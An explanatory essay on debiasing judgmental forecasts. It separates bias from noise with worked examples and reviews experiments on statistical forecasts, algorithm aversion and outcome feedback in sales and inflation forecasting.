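# Debiasing expert forecasts with statistical predictions and feedback on past errors, and what carries over to AI timelines

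## What kinds of forecast error can be corrected, and by what kinds of help?

Judgmental forecasting means predicting a quantity, a date or an event by human judgment, either alone or on top of a statistical model. Companies use it to predict sales, and central banks use it to predict inflation. Researchers use it to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some defined capability, a forecast called an AI timeline. Forecasting scholars once thought judgment made forecasts less accurate. By the time Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues published *Judgmental forecasting*, their 2006 review of 25 years of research, most scholars considered judgment indispensable because experts know things that aren't in any model's data.

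Experts also make systematic errors, which are the kind that might be correctable. Researchers have tried showing forecasters a statistical model's predictions and showing them the errors in their own earlier forecasts. How much each method helps depends on the kind of error the forecaster makes.

### Bias and noise

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. A positive error means the forecast was too high or, for a date, too late. Some authors subtract the forecast from the outcome, which reverses the sign. A forecaster's bias is the average of signed errors over many forecasts. Noise is the scatter of the errors around that average.

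Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe a team at a shooting range whose shots all land close together but well off the bull's-eye. That team is biased, and an onlooker could predict roughly where its next shot will land. The onlooker couldn't do this for a team whose shots scatter all over the target.

The two kinds of error add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

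Variance here is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring and averaging the errors in this form gives the identity, because the deviations sum to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

Take two sales forecasters, Ada and Ben, with four forecasts each:

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | +12, +8, +10, +6 | +13, −5, +12, −6 |
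| Bias | 9 | 3.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 9 | 9 |
| Bias² | 81 | 12.25 |
| Variance | 5 | 81.25 |
| Mean squared error | 86 | 93.5 |

Ben is much less biased than Ada but no more accurate. If the two columns described one person before and after a training course, the course would have cut the bias by more than half without changing the average miss. So a study that reports only a fall in bias does not show that forecasts became more accurate.

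The two also need different help. Subtracting 9 from each of Ada's forecasts shrinks her errors to +3, −1, +1 and −3, an average miss of 2, but subtracting 3.5 from each of Ben's still leaves him with an average miss of 9. These corrections were calculated in hindsight. A real correction has to be estimated from past errors and applied to future forecasts, and it works only as long as the bias persists.

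Ben's noise is harder to correct, partly because it may have two sources. Some of it may be his own inconsistency, meaning that he would have given a different figure from the same facts on another day. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces that part. The rest comes from events nobody could have predicted better, so training can't reduce it. Kahneman said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the formula makes bias and noise equally important in principle, yet people who think about judgment think almost exclusively about bias.

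A forecast can also be biased without being a mistake. Suppose a repair takes 10 days in three cases out of five, 20 days in one and 50 days in one. The median is 10 days and the mean is 20. Always forecasting the median gives a bias of −10 days and an average miss of 10 days, while always forecasting the mean gives no bias but an average miss of 12 days. Stephan Kolassa explains in the collective review *Forecasting* (2020) that the mean minimises squared error, the median minimises absolute error, and it makes little sense to judge one forecast by both measures. Forecasts of how long something will take are often skewed in this way, so an honest median can look like a tendency to forecast too early.

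Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, add a stranger case. When policymakers act on a forecast and their action changes the outcome, a forecaster who is unsure how they will react may do best, even by squared error, with a biased forecast. ("Feedback" in their title means this loop through policy.)

### Percentages, probabilities and ranges

An error of 10 units is large for a product that sells 20 a month and trivial for one that sells 5,000, so researchers often divide the error by the outcome to get a percentage error. The average of the signed percentage errors shows whether a forecaster leans high or low, and the average of their absolute values shows how far off the forecasts typically are. For example, forecasts of 120 and 160 against outcomes of 100 and 200 have percentage errors of +20% and −20%, so the signed average is zero and the absolute average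 is 20%.

Percentage error is undefined when the outcome is zero. For a quantity that cannot fall below zero, a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage, which makes low forecasts look safer than they are. Percentage error is also meaningless for calendar years. A forecast of 2035 for something that happens in 2030 is off by only about 0.25%, so error in years is a more sensible measure for dates.

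Forecasters give probabilities for events that either happen or don't, and researchers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, although some authors put a minus sign in front, which reverses the scale. Yael Grushka-Cockayne explains in *Forecasting* that the score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

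Forecasting well takes two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, five of which occur.

- Clara says 80% for five of them, of which four occur, and 20% for the other five, of which one occurs. Eight of her forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8, so her Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.
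- Dev says 50% every time and scores 0.25. He is perfectly calibrated and has no discrimination whatever.
- Eve says 100% where Clara says 80%, and 0% where Clara says 20%. She is completely wrong twice and scores 0.20.

Eve sorts the events exactly as well as Clara does. Her only disadvantage is overconfidence, and showing her that only 80% of the forecasts she is certain of come true could correct it. This feedback wouldn't help Dev, who needs better information about the events themselves.

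Ten forecasts can illustrate calibration, but measuring it takes many more. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of five unrelated events, exactly four of them will occur only 41% of the time.

Forecasters can also give a range. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times in ten. If a forecaster gives twenty such ranges and only eleven contain the outcome, her ranges are too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations elicited from forecasters* (Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes, 2017) describes underestimating uncertainty as a well-known problem of judgmental forecasting.

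Forecasters can easily game a 90% hit rate by giving nine very wide ranges and one very narrow one. A better measure adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, which for a 90% range is 20 times the distance of the miss. If the outcome is 63, a range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 60 = 80, a range of 35 to 70 scores 35, and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, where lower is better.

The wording of the question also matters. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, describe three main ways of asking experts about their uncertainty. The questioner can fix a probability and ask for the value ("by what year is the chance 50%?"), fix the value and ask for the probability ("what is the chance by 2035?"), or combine the two. A consistent expert's answers would imply the same beliefs under all three methods. In one behavioural experiment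 they survey, fixing the value performed slightly better than fixing the probability, and participants preferred it.

### Recurring errors in reading a series of numbers

In much of the research on forecasting bias, people see a chart or table of past values and predict the next ones. Three errors recur in these studies, and Petropoulos and colleagues note that neither expertise in the subject nor expertise in forecasting technique protects against them.

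People flatten trends when they forecast. After sales of 100, 110, 120 and 130, they might predict 136, where a straight line gives 140. The usual explanation is that forecasters anchor on the last value and adjust too little towards the trend. This makes forecasts too low on a rising series and too high on a falling one, so the average signed error over a mixed set of series can be near zero even when every forecast is biased.

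People also give the latest value too much weight. When a series varies randomly around a stable average, the best forecast is that average, but people's forecasts fall between the average and the latest value.

Forecasters also see patterns in noise. When given a model's forecast that has filtered out random movement, they adjust it to put the movement back in. Paul Goodwin writes in *Forecasting* that people make this worse by inventing stories to explain random changes and by believing afterwards that they could have seen the changes coming. Forecasters can also make the opposite error, dismissing a real shift in a series as noise and responding late.

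Other habits matter less here, but they show how much a task's framing can change a forecast. When forecasters predict several successive points, their forecasts vary as much as the data, as though they were imitating the series, when they should be estimating its centre. They also predict higher values for a series labelled "profits" than for the same series labelled "losses".

It is doubtful that the first two errors, flattening trends and leaning on the last value, are biases. De Baets, Gönül and Harvey, who wrote the part of *Forecasting* on judgment in practice, are reluctant to call them that. Real trends tend to die away, and real series often have some momentum, so these habits may serve people well outside the laboratory. In an experiment that uses a perfectly straight, computer-generated trend, the same habits are counted as errors. I therefore trust such findings more when the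 series and their outcomes are real.

### The kinds of help

Researchers classify help for forecasters by its content. *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (Legerstee and Franses, 2011), a study of sales forecasts for individual pharmaceutical products, describes four kinds. The table shows what Ada might see with each kind, and lists the two forms of performance feedback separately.

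| Kind of help | What Ada might see |
|---|---|
| Statistical forecast (a form of "task properties feedback") | "The model predicts 104 for May." |
| Outcome feedback | "April sales were 98." |
| Performance feedback on bias | "Your last four errors were +12, +8, +10 and +6." |
| Performance feedback on accuracy | "Your last four forecasts missed by 12, 8, 10 and 6." |
| Cognitive process feedback | "You raised the model's figure in 11 of the last 12 months." |

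A statistical forecast comes before the judgment and concerns the thing to be predicted, so, as Legerstee and Franses acknowledge, it is arguably not feedback. It can in principle reduce both kinds of error, because a fixed model always gives the same answer to the same data and ignores much of the random movement that distracts people. Legerstee and Franses read the earlier experiments as showing that statistical forecasts are generally the most effective kind of help and outcome feedback the least. But forecasters benefit only if they use the model's figure, and people tend to discount a computer's forecast when they understand its reasoning less well than their own.

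The two forms of performance feedback differ only in whether they include the plus or minus sign. With the sign, Ada can see that she should forecast lower. Without it, she and Ben would both learn that they miss by 9 on average, though only Ada needs a simple correction. Petropoulos and colleagues add that a forecaster who sees only the size of her errors cannot tell whether a 10% miss could be improved or is already the best anyone could do with such a noisy series.

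Bias feedback has a weakness too, because it averages past errors and opposite errors cancel out. Someone who forecasts ice-cream sales too low every summer and too high every winter may have an average error of zero and conclude that their forecasts need no correction. Showing each error separately avoids this problem. It also avoids having to choose how many past forecasts to average, since an average of only a few is unreliable and an average of many hides any recent improvement.

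Cognitive process feedback describes a forecaster's habits, such as how often she overrides a model and in which direction. A researcher may fit a regression to her past forecasts to estimate how much weight she gives to the latest value or the long-run average. This requires many forecasts, and the weights are hard to estimate separately because the possible influences overlap so much.

Goodwin and Fildes (2022), in *Forecasting with Judgment*, list other options: restricting when people may intervene, breaking a judgment into smaller parts, and correcting the finished forecast to remove its bias, which requires nothing more from the forecaster.

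### Why one outcome teaches so little

Outcome feedback is the easiest kind of help to provide, and most forecasters get it anyway. But a single error combines bias and noise, and the forecaster sees only the total.

Suppose a forecaster has a bias of +5, meaning her forecasts are 5 units too high on average, and her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. About 31% of her forecasts will still turn out too low. If she adjusts after each outcome, she will be reacting to noise and will raise her forecasts nearly a third of the time, even though she should lower them. Goodwin warns in *Forecasting* that news of the latest outcome reinforces the existing tendency to dwell on recent events.

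Averaging helps slowly, because the standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 16 independent forecast errors has a standard error of 10/√16 = 2.5. A bias of 5 is then two standard errors from zero, and the chance that the average has the wrong sign falls to about 2%.

Collecting the results of 16 monthly sales forecasts takes a year and four months. If each forecast takes a decade to resolve, making 16 one after another could take a career or more. Making them all at once is faster, but a single surprise can push them all off in the same direction, and 16 errors with a common cause carry much less information than 16 with separate causes.

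## Does seeing a statistical forecast make judgments less biased?

A forecaster can use a statistical forecast without waiting years for a record of her own errors. Most laboratory experiments have found that people forecast more accurately when they see one. It is less clear whether they also become less biased, because many published results cover only total error. De Baets and Harvey (2018), in *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, measured bias and scatter separately. Ordinary statistical forecasts reduced the scatter in participants' forecasts but left most of the bias. The bias almost disappeared only when the statistical forecast already accounted for the events that participants were misjudging.

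### How much a model's forecast could help

The simplest way to describe a forecaster who has seen a model's figure is to treat her final forecast as a weighted average:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast

The weight w is 0 for someone who copies the model and 1 for someone who ignores it. Suppose a forecaster would forecast 140 on her own and the model's forecast is 100. If she settles on 128, she has moved 12 of the 40 units towards the model, so w is 0.7.

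Bias follows the same formula. If her own forecasts are 20 units too high on average and the model has no bias, w = 0.7 leaves a bias of +14 and w = 0.3 leaves +6. If the model is biased, some of its bias carries over into her final forecast. If the model also ran 20 units too high, no weight would reduce her bias, but if it ran 10 units too low, w = 1/3 would cancel her bias exactly.

The weight that removes the most bias is not always the most accurate one. Finding the most accurate weight takes three figures: the mean squared error of her own forecasts (A), the mean squared error of the model's forecasts (B), and the average product of the two errors (C). C is large when she and the model tend to miss in the same direction, and it equals the covariance of the errors if the model has no bias. The mean squared error of the final forecast is

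w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight that minimises it:

best w = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

Suppose A is 900, B is 400 and C is 200. The best weight on the expert is then 200/900, or about 0.22. The table compares other weights when her bias is +20 and the model's is zero.

| Weight on the expert | Remaining bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
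| 1 (ignores the model) | +20 | 900 |
| 0.7 | +14 | 561 |
| 0.5 | +10 | 425 |
| 0.3 | +6 | 361 |
| 0.22 | +4.4 | 356 |
| 0 (copies the model) | 0 | 400 |

The expert is much less accurate than the model, but giving her opinion a small weight lowers the error from 400 for the model alone to 356, because some of her errors offset the model's. The most accurate blend still has a bias of +4.4. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.3 works almost equally well, but a weight of 0.7 makes her final forecast much worse than the model's.

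Her value also depends on how much her errors differ from the model's. If C rose to 400, the best weight on her forecast would be zero. An expert who studies only the same sales history as the model risks this, because she can easily repeat the model's errors and add her own.

### Experiments that measured total error

Sanders (1997), in *The impact of task properties feedback on time series judgmental forecasting tasks*, tested whether forecasters do better when given a description of a series but no model's forecast. The 98 participants, who all knew enough to interpret statistical information, forecast eight artificial series, working alone or in groups of three. Telling them what pattern a series followed and how noisy it was made their forecasts more accurate, particularly for the noisiest series. The description may have helped because these participants knew how much of the movement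 to ignore.

In their review, Legerstee and Franses report that statistical information improved participants' accuracy in experiments by Welch and colleagues (1998) and Remus's team (1996). Remus's participants did not improve further when they also received feedback on their own forecasting habits. Welch and colleagues, in *Accuracy of judgmental extrapolation of time-series data*, used 18 series that differed systematically in their levels and trends. In a separate paper, *Does feedback improve the accuracy of recurrent judgmental forecasts?*, Remus, O'Connor and Griggs (1997) were interested in series with structural instabilities, where the process behind the numbers changes partway through.

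Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, used a task closer to real sales forecasting. Their series followed regular patterns, but special events such as promotions occasionally disturbed them. They compared judgmental forecasts made with and without a statistical forecast, and they varied the noise, the complexity of the pattern and how well a visible cue predicted each event's effect.

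The model did not account for the special events, so the best response was to accept its forecast in normal periods and to add the event's likely effect in periods with one. Participants did neither reliably. They changed forecasts that were already highly reliable and ignored forecasts that would have been an ideal starting point. The model's forecasts improved their accuracy only under some conditions, mostly in normal periods.

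In these studies the participants could look at the model's forecast before forming a view. In *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts* (Lim and O'Connor, 1995), participants first made their own forecast, then saw the model's and gave a final figure. The model's forecast was poor, moderate or very good. The poor one repeated the last value of the series, and the moderate one used a standard method that damps the series' movements. The very good one was the average of the moderate forecast and the actual outcome, so its errors were half those of the moderate one.

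Better models led to larger gains, but participants still gave their own forecasts too much weight, even relative to the model that had partial information about the answer. After every round, they saw their final forecast, the model's forecast and the outcome. This feedback should have taught them to rely on the model, but they relied on themselves more as the experiment went on, and offering them decision support didn't help.

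Chance may be part of the reason. In the table above, the expert has a mean squared error of 900 and the model has 400. If we assume for simplicity that both are unbiased and have normally distributed errors, the expert will still come closer than the model about 37% of the time. An expert who judges by the latest few rounds, or who remembers her successes best, will find plenty of evidence that she was right to overrule the model.

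More sophisticated statistical models don't always help human forecasters. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a retail sales experiment by Abolghasemi and colleagues in which advanced statistical forecasts helped in some cases and not in others.

All these findings concern accuracy and leave open whether bias or scatter fell.

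### An experiment that separated bias from scatter

De Baets and Harvey recruited 153 students at University College London for their first experiment. Each student saw 40 charts of invented sales figures covering 50 periods, and clicked on the chart to forecast the next two. Bars marked past promotions and showed how much the company had spent on them. Some charts had 5 promotions and others had 20. The company planned a promotion for only one of the two forecast periods. De Baets's doctoral thesis, *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* (2016), gives the design and results in detail.

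A third of the students saw no statistical forecast. Another third saw a crude forecast from a model that treated promotional sales like any other sales. The rest saw a forecast from "cleansed" data, from which the researchers had removed the effects of past promotions. The cleansed forecast estimated sales in a period without a promotion, so students could accept it unchanged when no promotion was coming and otherwise only had to add the promotion's effect.

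In a second experiment, 50 other students did the same task with a forecast that already included the effect of any planned promotion. The table averages the published figures over the two kinds of series. A typical product sold 300 units in a normal period.

| Forecast shown | Average miss | Bias, normal periods | Bias, promotions | Scatter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | +15.4 | −9.5 | 7.3 |
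| Crude | 28.8 | +14.1 | −5.4 | 6.6 |
| Cleansed | 28.6 | +11.1 | −8.9 | 6.7 |
| Promotion effects included | 22.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 5.7 |

(The thesis defines error as outcome minus forecast, but its tables in fact use forecast minus outcome, as here.)

De Baets and Harvey measured errors against the best possible forecast rather than a randomly generated outcome, so the scatter comes entirely from the forecasters. The scatter scores can't be on the same scale as the other columns, because a bias of about 15 and a scatter of about 7 could not produce an average miss of over 30. The scatter scores are useful for comparing the groups but not for working out how much of the total error was scatter.

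Without help, students forecast too high for normal periods and too low for promotions. Their bias averaged only +3 across both kinds of period, so it would have looked negligible if the researchers hadn't analyzed the two kinds separately.

Seeing either the crude or the cleansed forecast reduced students' average miss by about 14%, or roughly half the standard deviation between students. Scatter also fell significantly. Every bias figure moved somewhat towards zero, but De Baets and Harvey found no statistically significant reduction in bias. With 51 students in each group, they could have missed a modest reduction. Cleansing the data made no detectable difference to accuracy, although they had expected a clear advantage.

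The students made poor use of the cleansed forecasts. In normal periods, these forecasts missed by an average of 5.8 units, but the students who saw them missed by 26.6. In promotional periods, the forecasts missed by 76.6 because the model did not account for the promotion, and the students reduced this to 30.6. If they had accepted the forecasts in normal periods and kept their adjustments for promotions, their average miss would have been 18.2 instead of 28.6. That is lower than the average miss of the group whose forecasts included the promotion effects.

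### Why the bias disappeared in the second experiment

De Baets and Harvey suspected that the students had stopped trusting the cleansed forecasts altogether. The forecasts were obviously too low for promotions, so students may have assumed that they were unreliable for normal periods too. The second experiment supports this explanation. Its forecasts for normal periods came from the same method as the cleansed ones, but the students' bias in those periods was +1.0, compared with +11.1 with the cleansed forecasts. The only changes were that the model handled promotions and that the instructions said so.

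The researchers ran the second experiment separately instead of randomly assigning students to all four conditions, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups of students. But the average miss was about one standard deviation lower than in the group with no forecast, so those differences are unlikely to be the main explanation.

The weighted average does not fully describe these results. Someone who always gives her own forecast the same small weight shrinks her bias and her scatter in the same proportion. In normal periods, the students' bias was about 94% lower than in the group without help, which implies a weight of only 0.06 on their own forecasts. At that weight, their average miss would have been little larger than the model's, but it fell by only a third, from 32.5 to 21.3. The students agreed with the model on average, but they went above it on some charts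 and below it on others.

According to De Baets and Harvey, people start from the average level of the whole series and then adjust too little for the presence or absence of a promotion. This explanation fits the series with 20 promotions. Promotions added about 75 units on average, so the mean of these series was about 30 units above the normal level, and students without help forecast 18 units too high in normal periods. The explanation fits less well for the series with 5 promotions, where the mean was only about 7.5 units above the normal level but these students still forecast 12.6 units too high. Something else must also have raised their forecasts, because adjusting too little from the mean could explain an error of at most about 7.5 units.

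*Using judgment to select and adjust forecasts from statistical models* (De Baets and Harvey, 2020) reports two later experiments with more favourable results about what people can learn. In one, 191 people looked at records of several models' past forecasts and chose the model they thought best. The chosen models' forecasts were more accurate than the average of the models' forecasts, especially when the models differed a lot in quality and the series contained little noise. In the other, 161 people made a forecast, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. Better models influenced them more, and with experience they followed the good models more readily.

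This is the opposite of what Lim and O'Connor found over time. One difference is that De Baets and Harvey's participants could see a visual record of how each model had performed. A chart of many past forecasts lets a person compare the model with the outcomes without having to remember which rounds it did well in. The 2020 results show that people can recognise a good model and move towards it, but neither result is about bias.

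### Why people give the model too little weight

People discount advice from other people as well as from models whose reasoning they can't follow, because they tend to think their own opinions are better founded than anyone else's. De Baets cites an experiment by Gardner and Berry, who offered people perfectly correct advice on a control task. Participants asked for the advice on only 44% of occasions and followed it 73% of the time when they received it, so it guided about a third of their decisions.

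Overconfidence can stop people from consulting a model. Sieck and Arkes asked participants to predict whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, given five facts about each juror. Participants could consult an equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did. They were highly confident in their own answers but performed worse than the equation.

People trust a model even less after seeing it make mistakes, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called "algorithm aversion". They let some participants watch a model make forecasts, then asked everyone whether to tie their pay to the model or to a human forecaster, often themselves. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. The students who distrusted De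 Baets and Harvey's cleansed forecasts may have reacted similarly, although those forecasts did need correcting half the time.

Other evidence appears to conflict with this. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but varied its supposed source. Laypeople moved their estimates further when they believed the advice came from an algorithm rather than another person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who forecast as part of their work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

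The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. People can trust an algorithm more than a stranger's judgment but less than their own. Also, Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's usually hadn't. Neither finding establishes how far people will move from a forecast they have already made, which is what matters for the weight w.

Findings on whether people prefer human or algorithmic forecasts also vary with the task. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, says people are more likely to discount a forecast from a statistical model than one from a human, the reverse of what Logg's team found. Harvey and De Baets (2024) compared forecasts that people make from a set of cues with forecasts they make from a time series. Fildes and colleagues credit Harvey and De Baets with reconciling some of the conflicting results.

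Some unnecessary changes have little to do with mistrust. De Baets suggests that forecasters may want a forecast to feel like their own work, or may overrule the model now and then to keep a skill they would need if the software became unavailable.

She also raises the possibility that people can't fully control their own consistency. Forecasters who have decided to follow the model may still misread the chart or weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, and persuading them to trust the model wouldn't prevent that.

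### Which remedies make people use the model better?

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining the model helps. Goodwin and Fildes gave some participants extra information about the statistical forecasts, and Legerstee and Franses report that this generally improved accuracy. It didn't help with series that had both a trend and a seasonal pattern, possibly because participants couldn't make sense of the information.

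De Baets and Harvey also told students who saw the cleansed forecasts that the model had removed the effects of promotions. The students could in principle have worked out from this that they should accept the forecast in normal periods, but they adjusted it anyway. An explanation of how a model works may need to include an explicit instruction about when to leave its forecast alone.

Letting people choose the statistical model may achieve more. According to *Human judgment*, users of forecasting software in laboratory experiments were more willing to accept a forecast if they had picked the model themselves from several. De Baets and Harvey's 2020 results suggest that this needn't reduce accuracy when people can see each model's track record, at least if one model is clearly better.

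Goodwin (2000) tested three simple changes to the way forecasters respond to a model:

- The model's forecast became the final forecast unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
- Forecasters had to write down a reason for any change.
- Forecasters stated the change they wanted, such as "+8", and not a new total.

Making the model's forecast the default and asking people for a written reason when they changed it both led them to use the model better and improved accuracy. Asking for the size of the change was less successful, probably because typing an adjustment such as "+8" takes no more thought than typing a new forecast such as "112", while the other two methods make people stop before making a casual change.

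Controlling forecasters' adjustments more tightly doesn't seem to work better. De Baets describes an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011) in which neither restricting adjustments nor guiding forecasters towards better ones improved accuracy, and forecasters resisted the guidance. Goodwin's earlier remedies may have succeeded partly because they left the decision to the forecaster.

A different approach is to show people how accurate each source has been. In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey (1999) ran three experiments in which people merged forecasts from several forecasters. In the first, participants learned the outcome after each round and gradually gave the better forecasters more weight, but their combined forecasts were still not significantly better than a simple average. Their weights were sensible overall but inconsistent from round to round.

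Fischer and Harvey removed this inconsistency with judgmental bootstrapping, which means fitting a formula to a person's past judgments and then using the formula in place of the person. These forecasts beat the simple average, which shows that the participants had learned something useful but weren't applying it consistently.

In the second and third experiments, participants also saw each forecaster's average absolute percentage error, updated every period. With this information, they beat the simple average on their own. The figures did not show the direction of the errors, but choosing weights mainly requires knowing their size. In the earlier example, a person who knew only the two mean squared errors could set the weights in inverse proportion to them. She would give the expert a weight of 400/1,300, or about 0.31, and her mean squared error would be 362, close to the minimum of 356.

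Fischer and Harvey's participants had one advantage over most experts, because none of the forecasts they combined was their own. People may find it easier to discount a stranger's forecasts because of a poor record than to discount their own. An expert who wants to use the method should compare her full record, including the months when she forecast badly, with the model's record over the same periods.

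Showing people their record once may not overcome overconfidence. Sieck and Arkes found in their first two experiments that neither showing people outcomes nor giving them ordinary calibration feedback reduced it. In the third, a stronger version of calibration feedback reduced it, and those participants then relied more on the statistical equation and made better predictions.

Forecasters can also take a plain average of their own forecast and the model's instead of combining them by judgment, as Harvey (2005) advises in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*. *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* supports this with 68 monthly series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. Averaging was far better than letting people combine judgmental forecasts unsystematically, and combined forecasts were more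 accurate than single ones.

Equal weights aren't always best. In the worked example they give an error of 425, slightly worse than the model's 400, because the expert is so much less accurate. The average beats the model alone only if A + 2C is less than 3B. Still, 425 is much lower than the 561 from a weight of 0.7, and averaging adds no inconsistency of its own. Equal weighting is a sensible default for someone who has no reliable record of either source.

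### When should the forecaster override the model?

A forecaster should override the model when she knows something important that its data don't contain. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* warns against adjusting a forecast to add a pattern the model seems to have missed, since that pattern may be only noise. The same textbook notes that large adjustments tend to be more accurate than small ones. This is probably because forecasters usually have a definite reason for a large change, while a small one may be only tinkering.

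Forecasters should add the effect of this kind of knowledge after taking the weighted average. Suppose the model predicts sales of 104 for May, and Ada predicts 120 from the same sales history. If 0.22 is the right weight for her prediction, the combined forecast is about 108. She then learns that a hospital will place a special order for 30 units, which the model doesn't account for. She should add all 30 and forecast 138. If she gave the order a weight of 0.22 as well, she would add fewer than 7 units and leave out most of an order she knows is coming.

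If she thinks the order has only an 80% chance of coming through, she should add 24, assuming she wants the mean and not the most likely figure. If the model already uses advance orders, she should add nothing, because otherwise she would count the same information twice.

A model can also go wrong when a disruption makes its fixed assumptions obsolete, and Fildes and colleagues point out that human forecasters can be valuable in such cases. But a real change and a run of random movement can look alike in a chart. A forecaster has a much better case for overriding the model if she can point to a cause, such as a new competitor or a change in the law, than if she is relying on the last three figures.

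The size of an adjustment can be hard to judge even when people know one is necessary. De Baets and Harvey's students could see every past promotion and its effect, but without help they still forecast promotional sales 9.5 units too low. Harvey recommends having more than one person estimate the adjustment, breaking it into parts, and keeping records that show whether past adjustments helped. He also finds it better to adjust the model's forecast than to make one's own and revise it after seeing the model's.

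Breaking the adjustment into parts can reveal a mistake that is easy to miss in a single estimate. Ada might ask how much of the hospital's order is extra demand and how much replaces its usual purchases. If the hospital would have bought 15 of the 30 units in May anyway, she should add only 15.

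## Does feedback on past errors make numerical forecasts less biased?

Experiments suggest that forecasters can learn from a record of their past forecasts, up to a point. When people saw how their earlier estimates had turned out, their later ones were usually less biased, in one experiment by almost half. Their accuracy improved less, and sometimes not at all, because many of them became less consistent or overcorrected.

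### Less bias but more noise in inflation forecasts

Outcome feedback is hard to test on a single series. Forecasters need to see April's sales before they can sensibly forecast May's, so every participant gets the feedback, leaving no comparison group. Niu (2021), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, avoided this problem by using a different country for each forecast.

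In the first experiment, people saw a table of an unnamed country's inflation rates from 2009 to 2018, forecast the rate for 2019, and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. They did this for ten countries in one session and ten more in a second. During the first session, one group learned the outcome after each forecast, for example that inflation was 0.48% when they had forecast 1.11%. The other group was not told the outcomes. Neither group received feedback in the second session, so if feedback had only made people try harder, its effect should have disappeared.

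Niu analysed 87 people after excluding 15 whose answers were extreme. Both groups forecast too high on average, but the group with feedback had slightly more than half the other's bias, and this advantage lasted through the second session. However, the feedback group's forecasts were noisier, which offset the lower bias, and the average miss did not differ significantly between the groups.

The extra noise may come from people's habit of imitating a series' fluctuations in their forecasts. Niu suggests that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, so they made their next forecasts more volatile.

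A small rise in noise can cancel a large fall in bias if noise was the larger part of the error. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a bias of 0.4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.9. Her mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.81 = 0.97. Halving the bias cuts the first term to 0.04, but if the standard deviation rises by 7%, to about 0.96, the total is back at 0.97.

The fall in bias still helps anyone who averages many people's forecasts. Suppose 25 forecasters all have these errors, and their scatter is independent. Averaging divides the variance by 25 but doesn't change the bias. Without feedback, the mean squared error of the average forecast is 0.16 + 0.81/25, or about 0.19. With feedback, it is 0.04 + 0.93/25, or about 0.08. Feedback more than halves the group's squared error, even though it doesn't reduce any individual's. Real groups would gain less, because the same surprises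 affect everyone's errors.

Niu's experiment contains a shared surprise of this kind. All the forecasts were for 2019, and inflation fell that year in 14 of the 20 countries, so anyone who repeated the 2018 figures would have forecast too high for most of them. Participants may have learned that 2019 was a year of low inflation rather than that they tend to forecast too high. Niu considers this unlikely because the feedback group's forecasts didn't drift downwards during the session. But the forecasts wouldn't visibly drift if people learned this from the first outcome or two, and the second experiment suggests that they learn about that quickly.

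### How much feedback do people need?

People sometimes learn a skill better when they get feedback less often. In Schmidt and colleagues' (1989) study of movement tasks, people who received less frequent feedback made larger errors while practising but smaller ones after the feedback stopped. Niu's second experiment tested whether the same is true of forecasting.

The experiment used the same 20 countries, and the final analysis included 388 people. Some received no feedback, while others received it after every forecast, every second forecast or every fifth. The feedback either showed the latest outcome beside the person's own forecast, or gave averages since the last feedback and stated the difference, as in "you overestimated by 0.52% on average".

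Feedback reduced bias by about a quarter. Two rounds of feedback in the first session worked as well as ten. Telling people their average signed error reduced bias no more than showing them the outcomes did, perhaps because they could already see from the outcomes which way they had missed.

These results make sense if people needed to learn only one fact, that their inflation forecasts were too high. Niu suggests a warning before the first forecast might work just as well, though neither experiment tested this. Forecasters whose errors follow a more complicated pattern would presumably need more feedback to discover it.

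Telling people their error may have had a different advantage, which was to avoid adding noise to their forecasts. People who saw only the outcome after every forecast had a noise score of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for people without feedback. People who were told their error showed no detectable increase in noise. Even so, Niu found no clear improvement in the average miss. In the overall test, the average miss appeared to vary with the amount of feedback, but no two amounts differed reliably.

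Participants in both experiments were also overconfident. On average, the probability they gave for being within 20% of the truth was 28 percentage points too high. Feedback reduced this gap by about 9 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. In the first experiment, people without feedback grew more overconfident in the second session, as if they assumed that practice alone had improved their forecasts.

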